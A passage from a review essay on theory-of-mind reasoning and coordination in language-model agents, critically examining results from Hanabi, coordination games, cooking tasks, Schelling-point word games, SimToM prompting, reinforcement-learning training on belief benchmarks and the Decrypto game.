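| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Any graph in the prompt, or none | About 20% | About 5 per condition |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Three options ranked using the graph | 100% | About 5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Correct graph | 100% | 10 |
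| Llama 3.1 70B | No graph | 60% | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Misleading graph | 40% | 10 |

The improvement in the weakest model, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, is too large to be chance. The model scored 12.5% with an outdated graph and 4.2% with a wrong one, so the graph's content mattered. Neither percentage is possible with the 20 trials per condition that Sun and colleagues report. On an easier control scenario, the model scored 90% with or without the graph.

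However, the text of the correct graph included the instruction "Do not play card 3". The model may have obeyed it without using any information about beliefs. Sun and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Testing the model with a graph that has the same facts but no instruction would show how much the beliefs contributed.

The stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, went from about 20% to 100% when it chose from three actions that a planner had shortlisted and ranked, using the graph to simulate where each would lead. With three random options instead, it got the finesse scenario wrong every time. Sun and colleagues ran 120 trials across six scenarios and four versions of the prompt, and 60 across six scenarios and two kinds of shortlist. If they divided these evenly, each combination had only five trials, and the model improved from one success in five to five in five. The planner had also already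 ranked the correct action first, so the result shows the value of the planner's reasoning more than the model's.

When Llama 3.1 70B saw the shortlist but could choose any action, it overrode the same correct recommendation in 18 of 20 trials. It was right in all 20 trials without the shortlist and in all 20 when it had to choose from it. In one case it noted that waiting might be appropriate, then played the card on the grounds that a colour hint is a direct signal to play. The two Gemini models overrode the advice in at most one trial in 20. Llama scored 100% without the shortlist but 60% without a graph in the other experiment, so its performance on this scenario seems to depend heavily on the prompt.

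The evidence that a misleading graph is worse than none is weak. Llama's accuracy was four in ten with the misleading graph and six in ten without one, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about two-thirds of the time. Sun and colleagues report a p-value of 0.011 for this drop, but in their statistical summary that value is for the comparison between the correct graph and the misleading one.

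In full games, the version with written conventions had the highest average, 6.4 points over five games, compared with 2.8 over 12 games for the baseline. That version also left out the transcript of earlier moves. Removing only the transcript raised the average to 4.2 over 18 games, so conventions can account for at most 2.2 of the 3.6 extra points. A related version that also tracked what the partner knew averaged only 3.9 over 12 games. These games mixed two models, and Sun and colleagues describe the five-game result as underpowered.

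In a cleaner comparison using only Llama, a belief graph raised the average score from 3.4 to 4.5, but with ten games per condition, this difference could be chance. Two further results are explicitly exploratory. With five players, a graph that included second-order beliefs lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's average from 3.3 to 1.7 over ten games per condition. In another test of that model, with five games per condition, the graph and the planner each lowered the score when used alone.

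*Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (Ramesh, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, also found that belief information helps some models and hurts others. It tested 17 models in teams of two to five copies of the same model, with ten games for each team size. One prompt added a list of what each card could still be, strategy advice and an instruction to calculate probabilities. This prompt raised the scores of nearly all the models trained to reason at length before answering, and lowered the scores of all but one of the others. The list may not have caused the improvement. When Grok-3-mini played one five-player deal ten times with each of several prompts, removing only the deductions from an earlier prompt raised its average score from 14.5 to 15.4.

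### Interpreting hints and predicting interpretations

In *LLM-HANABI*, Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) examined whether first-order or second-order reasoning is more closely associated with better play. Fourteen models each played 30 to 50 games in teams of five copies of the same model. Whenever a player gave a hint, it wrote down its reason and predicted how the recipient would interpret the hint. The recipient wrote down its actual interpretation. Another language model then scored how well that interpretation matched the hinter's reason (the first-order score) and the hinter's prediction (the second-order score).

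Across the 14 models, game score correlated more strongly with first-order inference, which is interpreting hints (0.76), than with second-order inference, which is predicting how hints will be interpreted (0.58). Every model also did better at first-order inference. DeepSeek-R1, which had the highest game score, got 87 out of 100 for first-order inference and 68 for second-order inference.

Liang and colleagues conclude that designers should prioritise first-order inference, but the correlations are weak evidence for this. With only 14 models, the difference between the correlations could be due to chance, and more capable models may play better for reasons unrelated to either skill. The first-order score also depends on both players, since a clear hint is easier to interpret. Most of the games went badly, too. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 30 on a 100-point scale, equivalent to 7.5 out of 25, and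 finesses are unlikely to matter much at that level.

### Newer models and stronger play

Scores have risen since then. The best models in Ramesh and colleagues' study averaged about 15 to 18. However, teams in that study kept their points after losing all their lives, while Hu and colleagues scored such games as zero. *The Convention Gap* (2026) paired GPT-5.4 and other models with rule-based partners and reports an average of 8.8, but it used altered rules, so the figure is hard to compare.

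Chirra and colleagues' programs do better, with lost games scored as zero. Each model had two hours to write and refine a program, which then played without consulting the model. The model could test its program against itself or against practice partners it wrote, but had no access to programs from other runs. The table compares the two-player programs with an off-belief agent. One partner is a pair of bots trained on human games, and another is a bot that follows the H-Group conventions and scores 21.1 when paired with itself.

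| Two-player agent | With itself | With a separately made copy | With bots trained on human games | With the H-Group bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.1 | 23.8 | 19.7 | 5.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra, no conventions supplied | 19.7 | 19.4 | 17.0 | 12.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra, H-Group conventions | 21.5 | 21.1 | 17.9 | 20.0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, no conventions supplied | 20.6 | 19.5 | 19.3 | 14.9 |
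| Claude Fable 5.1, H-Group conventions | 21.8 | 20.8 | 18.2 | 20.3 |
| Network guided by GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.3 | 24.1 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

The off-belief agent coordinates almost perfectly with separately trained copies but scores 5.2 with a partner that follows conventions people agree on in advance. Those conventions can't be derived from the rules of the game, so an agent has to learn them or be told them. Telling the language models the conventions raised their programs' scores with the H-Group bot by 5 to 8 points, but made little difference with the bots trained on human games, which may not follow the same conventions.

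The best all-round agent combined both approaches. Chirra and colleagues trained a neural network by having it play with copies of itself, and penalised it for choosing different moves from GPT-6 Astra's program. The program steered the network towards conventions that other players would recognise, and the network learned from far more games than any model could play while writing code.

Some of the programs model the partner explicitly. One written by Claude Fable 5.1 predicts which card its partner would discard before and after each possible hint, and favours hints that protect important cards. It also relies less on the assumption that a hinted card is playable after one such card loses a life, and drops the assumption after two. GPT-6 Astra's program checks its estimate of the partner's beliefs against the partner's visible hand, and reverts to the hints' literal meaning if the two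 conflict. Chirra and colleagues didn't remove these parts one at a time, so each part's effect on the score is unknown.

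## Coordinating without communication

Ana and Ben are driving towards each other on a narrow road. Each can pull over to the north or the south, and they pass safely only if they choose different sides. The north verge is wider, so a driver who doesn't consider what the other will do goes north. Ana expects Ben to do that, so she goes south. Ben expects the same of her, so he goes south too, and they collide.

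These drivers can't exchange hints as Hanabi players do, so they have only their predictions. Both are ToM-1 agents, and each has mistaken the other for a ToM-0 driver. If Ben had been a ToM-0 driver, he would have gone north and Ana would have passed him safely. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) use a similar example to explain why deeper reasoning sometimes makes teams of language models worse. They blame the combination of ToM orders in the team, whereas earlier researchers had blamed the models' limited ability or a tendency to overthink.

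### Matched and mismatched orders

Their definition builds each order from the one below. With s for the situation and Q for the total reward the team can expect, the agent's move is

- at ToM-0: the a that maximises Q(s, a)
- at ToM-k: the a that maximises Q(s, p, a), where p is the move a ToM-(k−1) partner would make

The prediction p is right if the partner reasons exactly one level lower. If the partner reasons one level higher, the partner's prediction is right instead. This works just as well, because only one of them has to make way. Mu and colleagues call a pair "aligned" when their orders of reasoning differ by one, so two agents of the same order are misaligned.

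The test used agents built on the language model Llama 3.3 70B. In the simplest task, two agents choose A or B at the same time for 15 rounds. Each earns 5 points if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same, so each can earn at most 75 points. They start from a failed round and, in one version, each sees only its partner's last choice.

Suppose both agents have just chosen A. A ToM-0 agent treats its partner's last move as fixed and switches to B. A ToM-1 agent expects that switch and stays with A. A ToM-2 agent expects its partner to stay and switches to B. Two ToM-0 agents keep switching together forever, while two ToM-1 agents both stay with A because each expects the other to switch. A ToM-0 and a ToM-1 agent succeed on the next move, and after that neither has a reason to change.

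Symmetry makes coordination difficult in this game because two agents that follow the same rule in the same position make the same choice, however many levels of reasoning the rule involves. An agent with second-order theory of mind (ToM-2) makes exactly the same moves as one with none (ToM-0), so coordination depends on whether one agent's order is odd and the other's is even.

The other tasks are less abstract. In two grid tasks, each agent has to reach its own goal without colliding or swapping places with the other. The second grid is narrower, so one agent first has to step away from its goal to let the other pass. In Overcooked, the agents put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, then plate and deliver it. Mu and colleagues made the kitchen symmetrical so that the agents could not use its layout to decide who does what. The table gives averages over 30 runs. A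 failed run counts as the maximum number of steps, which is 30 on the grids and 100 in Overcooked.

| Pair | Points, seeing the last move | Points, seeing a tally of past moves | Steps, first grid | Steps, narrow grid | Steps, Overcooked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToM-0 and ToM-1 | 75 | 75 | 6 | 7–8 | 44 |
| ToM-1 and ToM-2 | 75 | 75 | 6 | 7–8 | 49–51 |
| ToM-0 and ToM-0 | 0 | 12 | 30 | 30 | 100 |
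| ToM-1 and ToM-1 | 0 | 0 | 23 | 30 | 96 |
| ToM-2 and ToM-2 | 0 | 12 | 30 | 30 | 84 |
| ToM-0 and ToM-2 | 0 | 16–22 | 28–30 | 30 | 95–99 |

Matched pairs scored much higher than mismatched pairs in every comparison. Mismatched pairs earned their few points by luck. When agents saw a tally of their partner's moves and both kept alternating, the counts of the two moves ended up nearly equal. The model then chose more or less at random, so the two agents sometimes made different moves.

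### An agent that estimates its partner's order

An agent that meets a stranger doesn't know which order would match. Mu and colleagues' adaptive agent keeps three hypotheses, that its partner is ToM-0, ToM-1 or ToM-2, and works out what each would do next. It picks one hypothesis according to their past accuracy, predicts the partner's move from it, and chooses the move that fits. (The simulated bargainers in Colored Trails switch between orders in a similar way.)

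One version uses the Hedge rule, a standard method for combining advice from several forecasters. Every hypothesis starts with a weight of 1. After each move, the agent multiplies the weight of every hypothesis that predicted wrongly by e^−1, or about 0.37. It then picks a hypothesis at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

Say the partner is ToM-1 and both have just chosen A. The partner will stay with A, which only the ToM-1 hypothesis predicts.

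| | ToM-0 | ToM-1 | ToM-2 | Chance of coordinating next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| After one failed round | 0.37 | 1 | 0.37 | 58% |
| After two failed rounds | 0.14 | 1 | 0.14 | 79% |

Once the two coordinate, all three hypotheses predict that the partner will repeat its move, so the agent has no reason to change its own. These probabilities imply an average of about 70 points with a ToM-1 partner. With a ToM-0 or ToM-2 partner, two of the three hypotheses are correct from the start, and the average should be about 73. The agent scored 70.0 with ToM-1 partners and between 72.8 and 73.3 with the others.

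The other version, Follow-the-Leader, always uses the hypothesis with the fewest errors. It did slightly better with most fixed-order partners, scoring 75 with ToM-0 and ToM-2 partners and 70 with ToM-1, but it scored 0 with a copy of itself. Both copies begin by assuming a ToM-0 partner, so both stay with A. Each then concludes that the other must be ToM-1, and both switch to B. That makes the ToM-0 hypothesis look right again, and the cycle repeats. Two Hedge agents averaged 68 because their random picks soon differed and they needed only one success.

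In Overcooked, the Hedge agent got its first useful evidence at step 5, when both agents approached the pot. A ToM-0 partner tried to move into the same space, while a ToM-1 partner stood still to let the agent through. At step 6, the agent gave way to the ToM-0 partner but went ahead with its onion if the partner was ToM-1. With partners whose ToM order was fixed, the two versions finished in 44 to 58 steps on average, close to the times of matched pairs.

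The two-option game doesn't show that any of this requires theory of mind. The agent learns only whether its partner stays or switches after a failure, which it could also learn by keeping a tally. Even an agent that repeated its move after each success and tossed a coin after each failure would lose one round on average and score 70 with any of these partners, including a copy of itself. Mu and colleagues did not test such an agent. The grids and the kitchen offer better evidence, because the agent must work out there which moves each order would produce in a new position.

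Even in the kitchen, an agent could do well without modelling its partner. Mu and colleagues also tried a variety of partners, including a greedy planner and PBT, an agent trained by reinforcement learning that makes no estimate of anyone's order. The adaptive agents finished in 48 to 49 steps on average and PBT in 49, compared with 54 for the planner and 56 to 65 for language models of a fixed order.

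Matching also matters less when there are several ways to succeed. With three options instead of two, each move has two good replies, and choosing at random every round would earn 50 points. Mismatched pairs scored between 35 and 66, and matched pairs between 47 and 74. A ToM-1 agent sometimes did worse with a ToM-2 partner than a ToM-0 agent did. Mu and colleagues also raised the model's temperature from 0.1 to 0.9, which makes its choices more random, so the extra option may not explain the whole change.

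### Asking for a prediction first

Mu and colleagues built the prediction step into their agents. A simpler approach is to ask a language model to predict its partner's move before choosing its own. Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, using the Battle of the Sexes. Two players, one who prefers football and one who prefers ballet, choose between the two for ten rounds. If they choose differently, neither scores. If they choose the same option, the player who prefers it gets 10 points and the other gets 7.

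People often settle this game by taking turns, so the researchers paired GPT-4 with a simple program that alternated between the two options. GPT-4 chose its own favourite every time, so it coordinated in five of the ten rounds and earned 50 points. It would have earned 85 by following the alternation. Changing the wording, the order of the options and the payoffs did not fix this.

GPT-4 correctly predicted the alternation from round 5 when the researchers asked it for a prediction during the game, and from round 3 when it observed the same game between two other players. But it did not use its prediction when choosing its own moves. When the prompt made it predict the program's move and consider the outcomes before choosing, it alternated from round 5, which would bring its total to 71.

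GPT-4 failed for a different reason than the drivers did. The program ignores its partner, so a ToM-1 agent is perfectly matched to it. GPT-4 could already make the prediction such an agent needs (literal theory of mind), but it did not adapt its own moves to that prediction (functional theory of mind). In this game, changing the prompt was enough to fix this.

Akata and colleagues then had 195 people play ten rounds against GPT-4, with or without the prediction step. In the Battle of the Sexes, people coordinated more successfully and scored higher when GPT-4 used the step. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a player gains by betraying a cooperative partner, the step slightly increased cooperation but did not raise people's scores. People were also more likely to think the version with the prediction step was human.

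Some of the benefit may have come from reasoning of any kind, as with belief tracking in SOTOPIA-TOM. Without the prediction step, GPT-4 had to answer immediately with a single token (a word or part of a word).

Some later models also behave differently from GPT-4. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), pairs of models played a repeated Battle of the Sexes. By the final rounds, Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly and GPT-4o moderately well, while Llama 3.1 405B still mostly failed.

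### Groups that have to divide up a total

In larger groups, several agents may try to accommodate one another at once. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) gave groups of ten agents a game in which each agent guesses a number from 0 to 50, and the guesses have to add up to a hidden target. The agents don't see one another's guesses or know how many others there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

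Suppose the target is 85 and all ten agents halve the remaining range each time. They each guess 25, for a total of 250, then 12, 6, 9, 7 and 8. If they all guess 8, the total is 80, which is too low, and if they all guess 9, it is 90, which is too high. They can reach 85 only by guessing different numbers, for example if five guess 8 and five guess 9. If every agent expects the others to move up to 9 and therefore stays at 8, the total remains 80.

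Riedl compared a plain prompt, a prompt that gave each agent a persona, and a prompt that also told agents to consider what the others might guess and complement those guesses. With 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents per prompt, success rates did not differ significantly. However, agents told to consider one another settled into more distinct roles, and the current guesses of any three of them helped predict the group's next error. With the other two prompts, these guesses had almost no predictive value. A further analysis suggested that the added instruction raised success by about 3 percentage points by making the agents' guesses more complementary, but this estimate was only marginally significant.

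Riedl also tested four other models. The prompts that told agents to consider others also included the personas, so the effect of that instruction is the difference between the last two columns.

| Model | Groups that succeeded, plain prompt | With personas | With personas and "consider others" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% |
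| Qwen3 235B | 51% | 71% | 58% |

Personas helped every model, probably because they gave otherwise identical agents a reason to behave differently. The instruction to consider others added at most 2 points, and Qwen3 did 13 points worse with it. With about 100 groups per prompt, even that drop is borderline for a chance result. The instruction was also weak, since it told agents to halve the range first and to think about the others "only as a secondary approach".

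Qwen3's written reasoning suggests how such an instruction can backfire. After learning that 8 was too low and 9 too high, it often did not account for the possibility that the other agents' guesses might have changed. When it did, it could not find out how they had changed, and it could repeat the same reasoning without ever producing a guess. Sometimes it broke the loop by treating the others as constant, effectively returning to ToM-0. Riedl reduced the problem by adding a line telling agents to repeat their last guess if they reconsidered more than once.

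### A city with three suppliers

Agents that can talk have less need to predict one another, but a wrong prediction can still mislead them. In Kostka and Chudziak (2026), *Evaluating Theory of Mind and Internal Beliefs in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, three agents supply a city with food, medicine and security. Each agent handles one resource, collecting it at a depot and carrying it to three other districts. On each turn, an agent can either move to a neighbouring district or unload. Every district uses 10 units of each resource per turn and loses health once its stock of any resource falls below 20. The team's score is the districts' average health after up to seven turns per agent.

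The agents shared messages about what they saw and planned. In some runs, they also privately wrote down what they expected the others to do. In others, they wrote down their own beliefs about the city, and a logic program checked those beliefs for contradictions. Other runs combined the two methods.

GPT-4o did well in every version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as well, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse throughout. Kostka and Chudziak report that writing down expectations sometimes improved coordination among the stronger models, but that weaker models often predicted wrongly and then interfered with one another.

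Kostka and Chudziak's own results fit this only in part. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, did best when it wrote down its expectations of others and nothing else. They do not report how often each model's predictions were right, so it is hard to tell whether bad predictions caused the bad scores or whether weaker models were bad at both prediction and the task. GPT-4o scored well without the extra step, which left it little room to improve.

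### Cooking with people

People are harder to classify by theory-of-mind order than Mu and colleagues' agents, and they also adapt. In *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), 68 people made burgers with an agent based on GPT-4o mini in a version of Overcooked. The kitchen was a ring with narrow aisles, so players could block each other. The burgers shared ingredients, so one action rarely revealed which burger a player was making.

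The agent had an optional theory-of-mind module. Every 75 steps, the module read the history of the game, described the person's habits and preferences in words, and suggested how the agent should adjust. It might note that the person tended to prepare bread first and went for the most urgent orders. Each participant played three games with the module on and three with it off, without being told which was which. Depending on the participant's group, messages between the person and the agent could go both ways, one way or not at all.

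The table gives the average of each person's best score out of three games. A burger earned 15 to 25 points.

| Who could send messages | With the module | Without the module |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 165.0 | 163.8 |
| Only the agent | 169.7 | 168.5 |
| Only the person | 168.5 | 175.6 |
| Neither | 180.8 | 177.2 |

Across all 68 people, the module made an average difference of −0.2 points, which is effectively zero. Using the best of three games may hide some benefit, since this measure would not show whether the module prevented bad games.

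People nevertheless agreed more strongly that the agent understood them when the module was on, though the effect was modest, about a third of a standard deviation. They also reported understanding the agent slightly better. In their comments, they tended to judge the agent's understanding by how well its actions complemented theirs, such as whether it avoided repeating a job they had already started. An agent can thus seem more considerate without making the team more productive, and a designer who measured only satisfaction would have concluded that the module worked.

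Zhang and colleagues had first tested the module with a rule-based teammate. The average score over ten games was 136 with the module and 115.5 without it. They describe this as a significant improvement, but scores varied by 26 to 30 points between games, so the difference could still be due to chance with only ten games per condition. If the benefit was real, it may have disappeared with people because they were already adapting to the agent. The rule-based teammate never made way, so the agent had to do all the adapting.

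Messages did not help either. Teams that could message in both directions scored lowest, and most people sent fewer than one message per game. They complained that writing or reading messages took attention away from cooking, and they preferred to watch what the agent did.

### Choosing a word that both sides can find

The drivers could have avoided their collision if something had settled which of them should make way. Differences in what agents know can settle such choices, and *Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models use these differences. Its game relies on Schelling points, which are options that stand out to both players without discussion. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and they win if they choose the same word.

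Suppose one player is a tailor, the other is a surgeon, and the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The prompt tells both players who knows whose profession, and the expected answer depends on this:

- If both know, they should choose "stitches", which suits both professions. If each tried to accommodate the other, the tailor would choose "scalpel" and the surgeon "fabric", and they would miss each other just as the drivers hit each other.
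- If only the tailor knows, they should choose "scalpel". The surgeon can't aim for a word that suits an unknown partner, so the tailor has to make way.
- If neither knows, they should choose "bicycle", which has nothing to do with either profession.

In the version where only the tailor knows, a surgeon who thinks only about surgery still gives the right answer. Only the tailor needs to take the other's perspective, so the pair can succeed with a ToM-0 surgeon and a ToM-1 tailor. Which agent takes which role depends on what each knows. When neither knows, egocentric projection causes both to fail.

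Rocca and colleagues ran 1,260 games with 14 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the expected answer in nearly 100% of games when both players knew and when only one did. When neither knew, it did poorly unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. Most of the others, mainly smaller open models, gave the expected answer in fewer than half of the games when both players knew, and in about 20–30% when only one did. When neither knew, they did so in 10–30% of games with the prompt about the other player's knowledge and almost never without it.

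Most mistakes were about perspective. When only one player knew the other's profession, that player usually caused the failure by choosing its own word or the shared one, as if its partner also knew its profession. When neither knew, at least one player usually chose the word for its own profession.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had an advantage because Rocca and colleagues used it to write the ten scenarios, so the associations between words and professions were its own. They also used it to classify the errors in the models' reasoning. Each combination of model, prompt and condition covered only ten games, so one game shifts a score by 10 percentage points.

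The expected answer is also debatable when neither player knows. "Bicycle" is the odd one out, but "stitches" also stands out, as the only word related to two of the others, and both players can see this without knowing anyone's profession. If both chose it, they would have coordinated for a sensible reason, but Rocca and colleagues would have counted their success as accidental.

That objection doesn't explain the games in which the players chose different words. In their written reasoning for many of those games, the models correctly tracked what both players knew, but they failed to use this to choose the same word.

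## Viewpoint questions and household tasks for language models

In many of the failed word games, the models tracked what each player knew but ignored it when choosing a word. One possible remedy is to have a model first work out a character's viewpoint, then answer with everything else hidden. Wilf and colleagues tried this in 2023 with SimToM, the two-prompt procedure mentioned at the start.

### Filtering a story

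In the main example, a woman in a café fills a cup with steamed whole milk. When she isn't looking, a man replaces the milk with oat milk. She then adds cinnamon without him seeing, and both watch a customer receive the drink. The question is what kind of latte the woman thinks the customer got.

Models that read the whole story often answer "oat milk and cinnamon", which is what the customer really got. SimToM splits the task in two:

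1. The first prompt contains the story and asks which events the woman knows about. The model should keep the whole milk, the cinnamon and the customer, and leave out the swap.
2. The second prompt contains only those events and asks the question. Oat milk no longer appears in the text, so the model answers "whole milk and cinnamon".

If the question is about the man, the first step should leave out the cinnamon instead, and the answer becomes "oat milk".

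Wilf and colleagues tested four models on two question sets, BigToM and ToMi. GPT-4 wrote most of the text in BigToM, and the stories in ToMi come from templates in which people move objects between containers. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%, but a model could score lower by declining to answer. The table shows the percentage of false-belief questions each model got right when answering directly, after reasoning step by step, and with SimToM.

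| Model | BigToM, direct | BigToM, step by step | BigToM, SimToM | ToMi, direct | ToMi, step by step | ToMi, SimToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.5 | 31.5 | 70.5 | 28.3 | 24.0 | 40.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 41.3 | 52.3 | 61.8 | 39.3 | 16.5 | 35.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 41.0 | 56.3 | 70.5 | 67.3 | 34.0 | 81.0 |
| GPT-4 | 89.0 | 93.3 | 92.0 | 25.5 | 74.3 | 87.8 |

SimToM did better than step-by-step reasoning in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was GPT-4 on BigToM, where it had little room to improve.

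Using two prompts was necessary but not enough. When Wilf and colleagues put both steps into one prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on BigToM fell from 70.5% to 50.8%. When they kept two prompts but made the first one ask for general reasoning, accuracy fell to 37.3%. This is likely because the oat milk can't mislead the model when the text it reads leaves that detail out.

When people did the filtering without seeing the questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on BigToM rose to 96%, the same as on ToMi. The model achieved most of that gain by itself after seeing three worked examples of filtering, reaching 90.5% on BigToM.

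Filtering seems to reduce accuracy when no one holds a false belief. The published averages imply that GPT-4's accuracy on the other ToMi questions fell from about 94% to 88% with SimToM. Even with perfect filtering, GPT-3.5 Turbo got only 82% of all ToMi questions right, partly because some of them are about the true state of the world.

The method also depends on a narrator who knows everything. Wilf and colleagues tried it on 30 questions about real blog posts, where the model has to infer a viewpoint instead of deleting sentences. For a post about someone who hadn't replied to a message, GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly suggested that the person might be busy with schoolwork, but in other cases it invented the premise.

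Later tests were less favourable. Thiyagarajan, Parimi and colleagues (2025), in *UniToMBench*, compared five models with and without SimToM on questions with four possible answers. Accuracy on false-belief questions fell for all five:

| Model | Without SimToM | With SimToM |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 72.0% | 67.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.8% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 60.5% | 49.2% |
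| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 42.3% | 15.7% |

These figures contradict Thiyagarajan and colleagues' conclusion that their approach improved the understanding of false beliefs. GPT-3.5 Turbo's 15.7% is well below the 25% it would get by guessing, so it may often have failed to give a usable answer. On questions about where a character thinks an object is, the kind SimToM was designed for, GPT-4o's accuracy went from 96% to 97%. Its largest drop on false-belief questions, from 95% to 72%, was on second-order questions about what a container holds.

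SimToM helped GPT-4o on seven of the ten groups of questions, including those about what a speaker is hinting at. The two smallest open models, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 27B, did worse with it on all ten. The method depends on how well the model filters the text, because a sentence deleted by mistake can't be recovered in the second step.

### Training on viewpoint questions

Prompts leave the model itself unchanged. Training might teach it to take viewpoints without being prompted, but two studies of the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, reached different conclusions about whether the skill transfers to new questions. Both used reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote out its reasoning, gave an answer, and received a reward if the answer was correct.

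Sarangi and Salam (2025), in *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind*, trained a small language model on every combination of three question sets, Hi-ToM, ExploreToM and FANToM. Scores on the training sets rose sharply, for example from 27% to 91.5% on FANToM. On OpenToM, a fourth set kept for testing, the seven trained versions scored between 56.9% and 61.8%, compared with 59.2% for the model before this training.

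The skill did not even transfer to new types of questions about the same conversations. FANToM's training questions had two answer choices. When Sarangi and Salam asked the model trained on them to list the characters who knew a certain fact or could answer a certain question, it scored 40.9%, compared with 43.0% for the untrained model.

Hi-ToM questions contain up to four levels of nested belief, such as "she thinks that he thinks". Sarangi and Salam trained the model on the first three levels and tested it on all four.

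| Model | First order | Second order | Third order | Fourth order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 65.8% | 48.3% | 29.2% | 34.2% |
| Trained on first to third order | 73.3% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 94.2% |

After training, the model did best on the questions that should have been hardest, which it had not been trained on. Sarangi and Salam suspected that it had found a pattern in the templates.

Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) identified such a pattern in *From Shortcuts to Reasoning*. If the question is where Ana thinks Ben thinks Carla thinks the beans are, the answer is almost always where the beans were when Ana left the room, so a model can ignore Ben and Carla. This rule alone gives the right answer to 95% of Hi-ToM questions and 99% of the third- and fourth-order ones.

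Zhong and colleagues looked for similar shortcuts in eight popular sets of questions and found them in four. These included all three of Sarangi and Salam's training sets, as well as ToMi. The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-7B on OpenToM, where they had found no shortcut. Its accuracy there rose from 46.4% to 89.1%, and this time some of the improvement carried over to other sets:

| Training | ToMATO | ExploreToM |
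|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 62.0% |
| Learning to reproduce correct answers from OpenToM | 56.8% | 63.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on OpenToM | 70.4% | 71.0% |

Reinforcement learning on first-order OpenToM questions alone also raised accuracy on second-order ones from 45.7% to 74.3%. When Zhong and colleagues trained the model on ExploreToM instead, its ExploreToM score rose to 94.3%, but its Hi-ToM score fell from 43.6% to 35.3%. This matches what Sarangi and Salam had seen, so the choice of training questions probably explains much of the disagreement.

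An audit can only find shortcuts that someone thinks to look for, so Zhong and colleagues also changed small details in the stories to reverse the correct answer, such as replacing "likes" with "dislikes". Accuracy on OpenToM fell by 8 points for the model trained by reinforcement learning and by 17 points for the one trained to reproduce answers. The first model seems to have relied more on the details that determine the answer.

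The evidence for transfer is still modest. Training added 43 points on OpenToM but only 3 on ToMATO and 9 on ExploreToM, and the 9-point gain is on a set with known shortcuts. Both studies tested only answers to questions. In about 15% of the trained model's remaining errors, its reasoning was correct but it chose the wrong option.

### Hints that an eavesdropper can read

Researchers can also ask a model about another player's viewpoint during a game, just after the model has made a choice that should depend on the answer. In *The Decrypto Benchmark for Multi-Agent Reasoning and Theory of Mind*, Lupu, Willi and Foerster (2025) did this with a board game about secret codes.

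Suppose Ana and Ben share four numbered keywords: 1 star, 2 jazz, 3 thunder and 4 plane. Each turn, Ana receives a code of three different digits, such as 2-3-4, and gives one hint for each digit, perhaps "bass", "Zeus" and "takeoff". Ben and Carla both try to work out the code from the hints, but Carla doesn't know the keywords. Everyone then learns the code, so Carla gradually finds out what the hints for each digit have in common. Ana and Ben lose if Ben guesses wrong twice or Carla guesses right twice, and win if they last eight turns.

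Good play can require second-order reasoning. If the hints are "fusion", "Zeus" and "pilot", the last two suggest thunder and plane, but "fusion" could refer to stars or to jazz. Taken literally, the codes 1-3-4 and 2-3-4 are equally likely. Suppose Ben thinks that earlier hints would lead Carla to guess 2-3-4 with a probability of 60% and 1-3-4 with a probability of 20%. Ana wants to avoid interception, so she is less likely to have chosen these hints for 2-3-4. In the simplest version of the formula that Lupu and colleagues derive, Ben multiplies the literal probability of each code by the chance that Carla would miss it:

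- 1-3-4: 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4
- 2-3-4: 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2

He should therefore be 67% confident that "fusion" means star. He reaches this by considering what Ana thinks Carla will guess.

To test perspective-taking, Lupu and colleagues asked the model playing Ana to predict Carla's guess after giving its hints. Carla intercepted about 52% of the codes, but except for Llama 3.1 70B, all the models, including the reasoning models Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o1, predicted an interception on nearly every turn. They did so even on the first turn, when Carla knows nothing about the keywords and has a 1 in 24 chance of guessing the code. Reminding the models in the prompt that she didn't know the keywords made no difference.

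This looks like egocentric projection, because the code is obvious only to someone who has the keywords. A second problem, Lupu and colleagues point out, is that a player who expects an interception should choose different hints. The prediction had no apparent effect on the choice, as with the models that forecast an opponent's move in rock-paper-scissors but failed to exploit it.

Accuracy alone would have hidden the problem, because a model that always predicts Carla will guess the true code is right whenever she intercepts, about 52% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B predicted her exact guess less often than the other models, but it was the only one to account for her having to guess at random on the first turn.

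In a second experiment, the models played Carla and tried to guess the keywords. When a guess was wrong, Lupu and colleagues revealed the keywords and asked what the model had previously thought they were. Most models avoided answering with the real keywords, which they could not have known when they guessed, but none repeated its own earlier guess more than 10% of the time.

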